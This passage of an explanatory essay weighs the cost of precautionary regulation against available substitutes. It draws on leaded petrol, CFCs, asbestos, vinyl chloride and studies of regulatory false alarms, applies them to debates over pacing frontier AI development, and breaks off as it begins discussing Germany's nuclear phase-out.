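# Substitutes, forgone benefits and the cost of precaution about AI

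## Precaution, forgone benefits and the argument about AI

In technology regulation, precaution means restricting or slowing an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. What people lose as a result depends a good deal on the available substitutes. Suppose a regulator bans a solvent that toxicologists suspect of causing cancer, and a factory that used it to clean metal parts switches to another that works nearly as well. The factory pays for new stock and a little retraining, and its customers notice nothing. A technology that most trades use is harder to replace. If a government had restricted electric power in 1920, no single product could have lit homes, driven lathes and moved trams in its place, and most users would have had to use something worse.

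Some policy analysts hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is far more like electric power than like the solvent. They conclude that precaution about AI means giving up more benefits than precaution about a chemical, and that governments therefore need better evidence of danger before taking it. Others accept the comparison but reject the conclusion, arguing that governments could restrict only the most capable AI systems, leave the rest in use, and lose fairly little of the benefit. Both sides rely on a few concepts that people often use loosely.

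### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle makes precaution a rule. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when officials were under pressure to act on acid rain and North Sea pollution before scientists had settled the causes. Scholars have since counted more than twenty versions of the principle. For the argument about AI, the most important difference between them is how they treat cost.

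The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. When an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. Regulators who follow this text must still judge whether a measure is cost-effective, and the text does not assign the burden of proof. States have since extended the principle from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, according to the law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that it also covers AI. International lawyers still dispute how far the principle binds states outside environmental law.

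Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. One example is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in January 1998. It does not mention cost, and it covers threats to health or the environment even if the harm would not be serious. Some campaigners go further and would prohibit a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, a stricter standard of proof than a criminal court applies.

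Evidence that a restriction's drawbacks are too great can change the decision of someone who uses the weak form of the precautionary principle, because only that form requires weighing them. A supporter of the strictest form would have to give up that form before the evidence could change their decision.

### The cost of a restriction

Regulators who act on uncertain evidence can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a restriction that later proves unnecessary, and a false negative is a real hazard that nobody restricted. The victims of a false negative can be identified, but the losses from a false positive are harder to see because they are largely forgone benefits, the good that would have happened without the restriction. A cure that was never discovered is one example. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, suspects that people neglect these benefits even more because of loss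 aversion, the tendency to hate losses more than they enjoy gains. According to a piece on AI by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, he expects supporters of precaution to focus on the harm a risk might cause and play down the benefits that controls give up.

A substitute is something that performs the same function for the same user, and the judgement holds only for a given time, price and quality. A replacement solvent that costs four times as much, or reaches the market in ten years, is a partial substitute today. It may also bring hazards of its own, as some of the compounds that replaced ozone-depleting refrigerants did. With these terms in place, the cost of precaution is a simple sum:

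cost of precaution = forgone benefits − what substitutes supply + costs of complying and switching

The cost of a restriction depends heavily on how much of the lost value substitutes can replace, as these invented figures show. If the solvent is worth 100 a year to its users, its replacement supplies 95 of that, and switching costs 3, the ban costs 8. If another technology is also worth 100 but its users can recover only 30 by other means, restricting it costs 73, including the same 3 for compliance.

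A second calculation makes precise the idea that costlier precaution needs stronger grounds. Let K be the cost of precaution, H the harm that the restriction would prevent if the hazard is real, and p the probability that it is real. On average, a restriction does more good than harm when p × H is greater than K, or equivalently when p is greater than K ÷ H. If the harm would be 200 in both cases, the solvent ban is justified when the probability of harm is above 4 per cent, while the restriction on the second technology is justified only above about 37 per cent. The grounds for a restriction are therefore stronger when the hazard is more probable or the harm is larger. The test assumes that a regulator can measure harms and benefits on one scale and is neutral about risk, and both assumptions are harder to defend when the harm could be irreversible or enormous.

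### The case that precaution about AI costs more

Much of the evidence on acting too late comes from chemicals and similar hazards. A standard collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. The first, from 2001, gathered 14 case studies of occupational, public-health and environmental hazards between 1896 and 2000 and drew twelve lessons from them. The second added more long-known hazards, such as lead in petrol, mercury and the insecticide DDT, and newer concerns, including mobile phones, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. Outside specialists, most with long involvement in their subject, wrote the case studies, and other experts reviewed them. Nearly all the historical cases are false negatives. The editors admitted that the 2001 volume had neglected false positives, and they opened the second with an analysis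 that found them "few and far between" by comparison. The agency describes the project as an illustration of how much harm neglecting precaution can do, so the cases are not a random sample of early warnings. The lesson most relevant to AI is the seventh, that appraisers should examine other ways of meeting a need alongside the option under review.

The argument about AI starts from cases like these. Most of the hazards were substances with specific uses, and on this reading an affordable substitute was available for each use. Acting on the first warnings would therefore have cost little, which is partly why the governments that waited look foolish.

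The argument continues that AI offers benefits across the whole economy and that nothing can replace it. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam and electricity are the usual examples. Castro and McLaughlin (2019) applied the label to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the case written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Their examples included manufacturers that used AI to invent metal alloys, mining companies that used it to predict where deposits lay, and card companies that used it to reduce fraud. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) adds that regulators of steam and electricity waited until the dangers of specific applications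 became visible, and that in the meantime the technologies raised productivity, incomes and life expectancy. However, a technology can be useful across the economy and still have substitutes. A card company without AI could still hire fraud investigators, and how well people and older software could replace AI has to be judged job by job.

The cost of precaution is the benefit lost minus what substitutes supply. If AI has large benefits and few substitutes, the cost of restricting it is therefore nearly its whole value. Castro and McLaughlin cited a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could raise world output by 14 per cent by 2030. If the benefits are of that order, restricting AI costs far more than restricting any one chemical, and the probability of harm needed to justify the restriction rises in proportion.

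Castro and McLaughlin turned this reasoning into a rule, the innovation principle. They argue that the great majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest and reversible risks, so government should clear the way for new technology, leave most harms to markets, tort law and existing statutes, and add rules only where those would fall short and the harm would be more than minor. ITIF (2019) released the paper with a summary from Castro: "We should not let speculative concerns hold back the concrete benefits AI can bring." The term had an earlier and milder use in Europe. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the European Risk Forum proposed it in a 2013 open letter to the heads of the EU institutions, as a duty to assess and address how each new policy would affect innovation. That version obliges regulators to count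 forgone benefits, whereas ITIF's presumes that new technology should be permitted.

In their 2019 paper, Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle in its strong form, with the burden of proof on the innovator, so some of their objections don't apply to a regulator who already weighs costs. They also grant that the principle makes sense for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic." Their refusal to extend it to AI therefore depends on a judgement about the size of the harm as well as the size of the benefits. They made that judgement quickly, dismissing Elon Musk's warnings about AI as nonsense.

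Opponents of regulation have since applied the argument to the most capable AI models. When California's legislature debated a bill on these models in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", and the state's Chamber of Commerce predicted that it would discourage innovation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports and answers both objections. It concedes that AI's potential benefits are too great for humanity to forgo developing it, but concludes that they cannot justify delaying regulation when the possible harm is human extinction.

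### The reply from targeted limits

Advocates of limits on AI can accept that forgone benefits count against precaution and still dispute which benefits to include. A restriction forgoes only the benefits of what it restricts, for as long as it lasts, so nobody can estimate what "precaution about AI" would forgo without specifying the measure and its duration. An OECD thought experiment illustrates this with a modern regulator who knows about global warming and receives the first application to run a steam engine. Refusal might have prevented climate change, but it would also have forgone industrialisation and the escape from general scarcity. The regulator could instead, for example, issue a permit that requires periodic review of the engine's effects, or allow a series of small pilots. Either option would forgo much less than a ban.

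According to the same reply, limits on AI can restrict some capabilities, developers or uses and leave the rest available. Pacing, which became the best-known proposal of this type in 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without halting AI development or use. Frontier systems are the most capable models at a given date, including those that developers have not yet released. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, named OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among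 them. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but not for a slowdown itself. Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Proposals of this kind differ from the eleven policies on ITIF's 2019 list, none of which concerned the training of the most capable models. The policies Castro and McLaughlin objected to included bans on driverless cars and on government use of facial recognition, a safety board for algorithms, and a New York rule that made companies pay for police supervision of road tests. Castro and McLaughlin favoured "targeted solutions", by which they meant remedies for specific problems once they occur, whereas advocates of pacing want to act on a capability before it has done damage.

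The reply also holds only if most of AI's benefits can come from systems that a limit would still allow. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, said that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. In her view, today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because users have barely begun to exploit them. Slow adoption gives her view some support. In November 2026, Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observed that mainstream businesses were taking up AI slowly, and asked why laboratories used so much computing power on models that only a few customers could use fully.

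The advocates argue that existing models can substitute for the model that a limit delays, much as the second solvent stood in for the first. Society then forgoes only the extra benefits of the delayed model for the length of the delay, which they consider a modest loss. Amodei's own hopes fit poorly with that conclusion. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which no present model can do, so some of the benefits he values most may require models more capable than the limit allows.

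People who want to slow the frontier also disagree widely about how long a limit should last. Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's "great benefits". Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes ending production of chips that can train new frontier models but still making chips that run approved ones, so that states keep the economic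 benefits of existing AI. According to the article, such a pause could last a decade or more. The longer a limit lasts, the more the forgone benefits depend on what the missing models would have done, so an estimate for a delay of one or two years is a poor guide to a delay of ten.

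## Whether past hazards had ready substitutes

The argument that AI is unusually costly to restrict depends on older hazards having had ready substitutes. Whether a substitute was ready depends on whether it existed when the first warning came, whether it did the same job, what it cost, and who would have paid for the switch. In the 1920s, for example, alcohol stopped engines from knocking about as well as lead did, but it cost more, and the firms that stood to lose from the change told the government that no alternative existed.

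The European Environment Agency's case studies are a reasonable place to test the assumption. The 2001 volume selected well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them, and did not select them by whether a replacement was available. The table below covers seven hazards from the two volumes and shows what substitutes were available for each at the date of the first credible warning.

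| Hazard and main use | First credible warning | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, to stop engine knock | 1922 | A substitute existed: alcohol and benzene blends worked, but cost more |
| Benzene, as a solvent for rubber and glue | 1897 | Other solvents could do much of the work |
| PCBs, in paints and as an insulating fluid in electrical equipment | 1930s | Substitutes existed for paints; the older insulating oils caught fire more easily |
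| DES, a hormone drug, to prevent miscarriage | 1938 | No substitute needed, because the drug did not work |
| CFCs in spray cans | 1974 | A cheaper substitute existed |
| CFCs in refrigeration and electronics | 1974 | Chemists knew of possible replacements, but nobody sold them |
| Asbestos, for insulation and steam seals | 1898 | Partial substitutes for insulation, nothing as good for hot seals |
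| Newfoundland cod, for food and income | mid-1980s | Shoppers could buy other fish; fishing towns had no other trade |

British chemists first made DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic oestrogen, in 1938, and researchers soon reported tumours in animals that received it. American doctors nevertheless began prescribing it in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, based on studies without proper comparison groups. In 1953 William Dieckmann and his colleagues at the University of Chicago published a trial in which about 1,600 pregnant women took either DES or a placebo. The drug did not reduce miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when physicians in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

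Banning DES in pregnancy after the 1953 trial would have sacrificed no medical benefit. Before the trial, a regulator would have had to treat the claimed benefit as possibly real, so a ban would have seemed to sacrifice more than it did. One of the twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency drew from its cases is that appraisers should examine a product's claimed benefits as systematically as its risks.

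Asbestos and cod fit the assumption of ready substitutes worst. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. By then, according to the European Environment Agency, past exposure was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. A ban in 1898 would have caused problems for anyone who ran a steam engine, but it could still have been worth it, because the expected harm was large enough to outweigh even a high cost. With cod, the only precaution available was to catch fewer fish. Canada waited until 1992, when the stock had collapsed, to close the fishery, and the closure put about 30,000 people out of work.

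### Leaded petrol and the alcohol alternative

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to sell cars with high-compression engines, which were more powerful but "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a GM chemist, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol prevented this. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the agency's second volume. GM did not begin selling the fuel until February 1923, so no motorist depended on it when Clark gave his warning.

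Midgley already knew of another way to stop the knock. Two months before his discovery he had driven a high-compression car, running on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, from Dayton to an engineers' meeting, where he told the audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Government engineers had run more than 2,000 tests on alcohol and petrol engines in 1907 and 1908. By 1925, according to a US Commerce Department report, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used anti-knock additives other than lead, mostly alcohol.

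Once the makers had invested in lead, they said something different in public. Workers in their plants had begun to die of lead poisoning in 1923 and 1924, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had banned sales. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives with industry and public health experts over several days that May, but the conference closed after one day. During a break Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, told Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, and he offered her twice her salary to name one.

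Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, compared these statements with company papers. A few months after the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil, which was a partner in the lead business, wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol in preventing knock. Kettering had originally thought of lead as a temporary measure. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, he wanted higher compression partly so that cars could switch to alcohol when oil ran short, which experts then expected by the 1940s or 1950s.

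A US government expert committee reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. One member, C. E. A. Winslow of Yale, had recommended continuing the search for alternatives, but the final report left this out. In 1933 US military engineers found that petrol with 20 per cent alcohol matched leaded petrol almost exactly in power and usable compression, and nobody published the result.

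Much of this history comes from one scholar, since Kovarik also wrote the account of alcohol in Needleman and Gee's chapter, and he set out to show that historians had wrongly accepted the companies' claim. The internal letters he quotes are strong evidence that the makers knew of alternatives that worked. They are weaker evidence about price and supply, on which the record is mixed. Midgley said in 1921 that alcohol from farm waste could run every American vehicle, at two dollars a gallon. The Ford Motor Company told Winslow that alcohol reportedly cost between 10 and 20 cents a gallon to produce. In a 20 per cent blend, the alcohol in each gallon of fuel would have cost 40 cents on Midgley's figure and 2 to 4 cents on Ford's, minus the price of the petrol it replaced, while a penny's worth of lead did the same job.

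Supplying enough alcohol would also have been a problem. In 1923 Midgley hoped to capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year, which implies a national market of about 6 billion gallons. Blending 10 to 20 per cent alcohol into all of it would have taken 600 million to 1.2 billion gallons a year. Only high-compression engines needed the additive at first, so producers might have had time to expand, but a regulator in 1925 could not have counted on that.

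In the 1930s, about 2,000 service stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol, but it cost wholesalers and retailers an extra penny to handle, and the plant closed by 1939. This was a poor test of the market, because the lead producers refused to let dealers who used alcohol sell their additive wholesale, and the US government later won an antitrust case against them. Alcohol was probably a partial substitute that performed as well as lead but cost somewhat more, and most of the supply had yet to be built. With a switch to alcohol, motorists would have paid a little more and the lead partnership would have lost its profit. Because the switch didn't happen, the harm fell mostly on children, whose brains lead damages at low doses.

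American refiners sold leaded petrol until 1986. Some of the pressure to stop came from GM, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Needleman, a paediatric researcher, recalled asking a DuPont representative over dinner why a company with so many good chemists had never developed a safer additive. The man replied that DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million on research. This is one person's recollection, but DuPont's better-documented conduct over CFCs was similar.

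### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were also Midgley's work. In 1928 he and two colleagues identified them as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluid for circuit boards. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

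CFC makers disputed the science and stressed the cost. DuPont, the largest producer, said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

Spray cans accounted for about half of the ozone-depleting emissions of the time, and their CFCs turned out to be easy to replace. Companies could fill the cans with hydrocarbon gases or sell pumps and roll-on sticks instead. Johnson Wax announced its switch in 1975, others followed, and the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, add that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched on their own initiative.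 European firms kept denying that alternatives were available while European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

Makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics had no ready substitute for CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports that DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, all of them too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports lowered the estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that substitutes could never compete with CFCs because they cost more; customers had no reason to pay extra while they could still buy CFCs.

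In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and within a year DuPont expected strict American rules. In September 1986 the company supported international limits, and the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. DuPont expected these to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, while a team of experts assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1987 estimated that they would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs. This mattered little to most buyers because the refrigerant made up a small share of the price of a refrigerator.

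DuPont also expected to profit more from specialised chemicals that few rivals could make than from CFCs, which had become a cheap bulk product. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, attributes the treaty's success partly to the chemical industry's move from opposition to support.

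Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required CFC production to be halved by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end production by that date. Buyers moved quickly. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based way to clean electronics that worked as well as the CFC solvent. Car makers jointly promised to adopt a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, before it was in commercial production or had regulatory approval, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. Andersen and colleagues calculate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the former uses had changed to other fluorine-based chemicals. The rest had been replaced by quite different technology, reduced by better containment, or dropped because people could do without the product. Several of these authors worked for the treaty's own institutions and have an interest in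 its reputation, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had no such role, also found that electronics firms had moved faster than DuPont expected.

Economists disagree about how available CFC substitutes were before the Montreal Protocol was signed. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) disputes the familiar account that agreement was easy because the substitutes were ready. An earlier version of the paper compared the substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. Relative to those molecules, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent after the signing.

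This is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's finding, though they say that producers had identified alternatives by the early 1980s. Chemists knew which molecules might work, but most of the research needed to turn them into safe products at a tolerable price came later. It is less certain how much of the increase was due to the treaty, because the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules both came in the two years before it.

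### Regrettable substitution

Regulators speak of regrettable substitution when a replacement turns out to be harmful itself. HFC-134a does no direct chemical damage to the ozone layer, but The Open University describes it as a very powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs too. Another stopgap, HCFC-22, had a fifth of the ozone-depleting power and about a sixth of the warming effect of the CFC it replaced in food packaging, but the parties later phased it out as well.

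Some substitutes raised concerns of their own. When refiners removed lead from petrol, some turned to MTBE, an additive that Californians came to blame for contaminating their water. Kovarik notes that ethanol, the alternative to lead in 1921, then replaced MTBE. Bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics and till receipts, can mimic oestrogen. After public concern about it grew, manufacturers advertised products without it, and many receipt makers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. Laboratory studies later found that bisphenol S also acts on hormones, at roughly similar strength in many tests.

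Swaps like these happen partly because the easiest replacement is usually a similar molecule, which fits the same machinery and may share the property that caused the trouble. The calculation of the cost of precaution counts only the benefits a substitute supplies, so a regulator who ignores the substitute's own harm will overstate what the restriction achieves. In 1991 a US appeals court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban partly because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly weighed the dangers of the replacements, including those in car brakes.

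### The essential-use test

A single chemical often has some uses that people could give up immediately and others for which they have no substitute. The parties to the Montreal Protocol therefore judged each use separately. Under a 1992 decision, a country may ask to keep using a banned substance if the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Users must also take all economically feasible steps to reduce emissions, and they qualify only if stocks and recycled supplies cannot meet the need.

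Asthma inhalers with CFC propellant were exempt from the CFC phase-out for years as an essential use, until companies had developed other kinds. When American manufacturers had to switch, patients paid more because the cheap generic inhalers contained CFCs and left the market.

Halons, firefighting gases that strongly deplete ozone, show how much examining each use separately can reduce the loss from giving up a substance. The European Commission (2016) says that developed countries banned them widely as alternatives became available. Andersen and colleagues report that 90 per cent of halon emissions came from testing and training rather than from fighting fires. They add that experts found water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment, and that storing copies elsewhere was a better safeguard against data loss. The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended halon production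 in 1994, two years before that of any other ozone-depleting substance, although a few uses still had no proven replacement.

An invented example shows how the test affects the cost of precaution. Suppose a chemical is worth 100 a year. Of this, 90 comes from ordinary uses, where a substitute supplies 95 per cent of the value, and 10 comes from a medical use with no substitute. A complete ban forgoes 14.5 a year, 4.5 from the ordinary uses and 10 from the medical one. A ban that exempts the medical use forgoes only 4.5.

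Some scientists and officials now want to apply the test to PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds that break down extremely slowly and are used in products from waterproof jackets to the seals in chip factories. In 2019 a group of chemists led by Ian Cousins proposed sorting PFAS uses into those that are convenient but not necessary, those that matter but have alternatives, and those that matter and have no alternatives yet. Only uses in the last group would continue, and only until someone found a replacement. In 2023 five European governments proposed restricting the whole family across the EU, with temporary exemptions mainly for uses that lack alternatives, and in 2024 the European Commission published criteria for deciding when a use is essential.

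Judging whole families of chemicals together makes it harder for a company to replace one harmful compound with a related one. But someone must decide what society needs, and people will disagree about whether that includes ski wax or stain-proof carpets. Regulators also depend on manufacturers to tell them whether an alternative exists, and the makers of leaded petrol falsely claimed that none did.

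### Substitutes and the decision to act

Ready substitutes existed in the case of sprays and many solvents, and of leaded petrol if a higher price and a new supply industry count as ready. There was no ready substitute in refrigeration in 1974, in steam seals in 1898 or in the Newfoundland cod towns, so precaution in those cases would have caused substantial losses at the time, however it looks now.

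For refrigeration, the answer also changed because governments acted. In 1982, DuPont would have told an official that no substitute could compete with CFCs, which was correct at that year's prices. In 1986 the industry said it could supply one within five years. Its chemists had made no great discovery, but they now expected a market for a more expensive product. By contrast, once lead dominated the petrol market, knowledge of the alternative faded so completely that Thomas Reed, who began work on alcohol fuel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, had not heard of the earlier research.

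Restricting a hazard cannot always produce a substitute. CFC producers already had candidate molecules, few competitors and customers who barely noticed the price, but no law could have replaced the cod that Newfoundland towns depended on. Industry has had decades to replace the hazardous chemicals, whereas no government has yet given anyone much reason to replace AI. A fair comparison would therefore consider the chemicals at the time of the warnings, when several seemed indispensable to their users.

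## What precaution has cost in the past

Companies facing a restriction usually forecast ruinous costs. Economists have sometimes checked these forecasts later and found many of them too high. A smaller group of studies measured the benefits people lost because of a restriction, and some of those losses were very large.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation, from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare that a handful of cases at one site was enough to cause concern. US rules then allowed up to 500 parts per million of the gas in workplace air. In October 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 part per million, averaged over a working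 day.

Manufacturers said that no plant could meet OSHA's limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride gas. The consultants Arthur D. Little, working for the plastics industry's trade association, calculated that closing the industry would cost the country at least $65 billion and about two million jobs. OSHA's consultants expected compliance to cost about $1 billion. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the case and found that the industry had spent roughly a quarter of that $1 billion. Goodrich had developed a way to strip leftover gas from the plastic before it left the sealed vessels, and licensed the method to competitors. Most plants complied within a couple of years.

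Without the standard, the plants would have kept exposing workers to more of the gas, though fear of lawsuits would probably have led some to reduce exposure anyway. The standard led them to make the same plastic in better-sealed equipment, and PVC's users lost nothing. The trade association's figure was far too high because it measured PVC's value to the economy, which would have been the cost only if nobody had found a way to comply. The forecast that AI could raise world output by 14 per cent can be misused in the same way, as an argument against limiting some AI systems.

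### Forecast costs and actual costs

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total direct cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

The most common reason that total costs fell below forecasts was that the rule reduced pollution less than the agency had expected, because the agency had misjudged what firms were already doing or because some firms did not comply. Suppose that an agency expects 100 factories each to buy a filter for $1 million. If 30 of them already have one or ignore the rule, the total cost is $70 million instead of $100 million, even though the agency predicted the price of each filter correctly. The air also improves less than the agency promised. Harrington and his co-authors therefore suspected that agencies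 had overestimated benefits too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future that support this suspicion. According to Cato, regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by a quarter or more, and had underestimated 6.

For ordinary OSHA and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as they were too low. In the journal version of their study, published in 2000, Harrington and colleagues found that unexpected innovation explained many of the overestimates, especially under rules that used economic incentives. A firm that pays for each tonne it emits can look for the cheapest way to cut emissions, which may be one the agency's engineers had not considered.

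Later work has added few cases. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, a working paper for the EPA, could draw on peer-reviewed studies of only 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how firms had complied, and only some gave much information on the cost per unit.

The average ratio of forecast to actual cost, a common summary of such studies, also exaggerates the bias. If an agency forecasts double the true cost in half of its cases and half the true cost in the rest, its errors are balanced, but the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, which looks like a tendency to overestimate by 25 per cent.

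Given this record, a regulator has good reason to discount an industry's forecast of ruin and weaker reason to discount the government's own forecast. However, these studies measured what firms spent to comply, which was most of the cost of precaution where firms could keep making the same product. They provide very little evidence about restrictions that removed a product altogether, which matter most to critics of precaution about AI.

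### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" comes from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed academics, industry experts, campaigners and think-tank staff, and collected 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a risk that did not exist.

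They accepted a case only if regulators had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed. They classed 28 of the other 84 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11, nobody had regulated anything; health agencies, for example, kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine throughout the scare about autism. Seven of the claims had considered only one of several hazards, and six involved a trade-off between two risks, such as cancer from the nitrites in bacon and botulism without them.

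Two of the four accepted cases did not restrict anything. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a rare neurological disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize in case a crop disease returned as badly as the year before. The other two cases are a 1977 rule that required American firms to put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, and the long reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let companies kill bacteria in food with radiation.

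The criteria favour precaution, although the collection of cases does not, since most of the 88 came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a measure as justified if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, however small the risk. They counted it as a false positive only if there was confident evidence of harmlessness, which scientists seldom produce. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. If all 32 undecided cases eventually met the test for a false positive, the total would rise from 4 of the 88 cases (5 per cent) to 36 (41 per cent). Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could try.

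They also don't ask whether a restriction did more good than harm. They class DDT as a real risk, for instance, although critics complained that less DDT meant more malaria. They put nuclear power among the claims that took too narrow a view of risk, because of radioactive waste and because high costs had stopped American utilities from ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. They class genetically modified organisms as undecided, and none of the 88 cases is a new medicine that regulators held back. The restrictions that economists have found most expensive are therefore either missing from the collection or not among the four.

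Hansen and Tickner support the idea that substitutes limit the harm from mistaken precautions. They argue that the delay to food irradiation hardly affected consumers, because better hygiene in factories could achieve the same result. That is partly a claim about what factories should have done, since food-borne disease still cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year on one 1993 estimate. But the loss from the delay was probably small even without better hygiene. The US Department of Agriculture expected that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save at most $50 million a year, and shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after the FDA approved it.

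### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany, which had been getting about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, closed 8 of its 17 reactors almost at once and 2 more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of these closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

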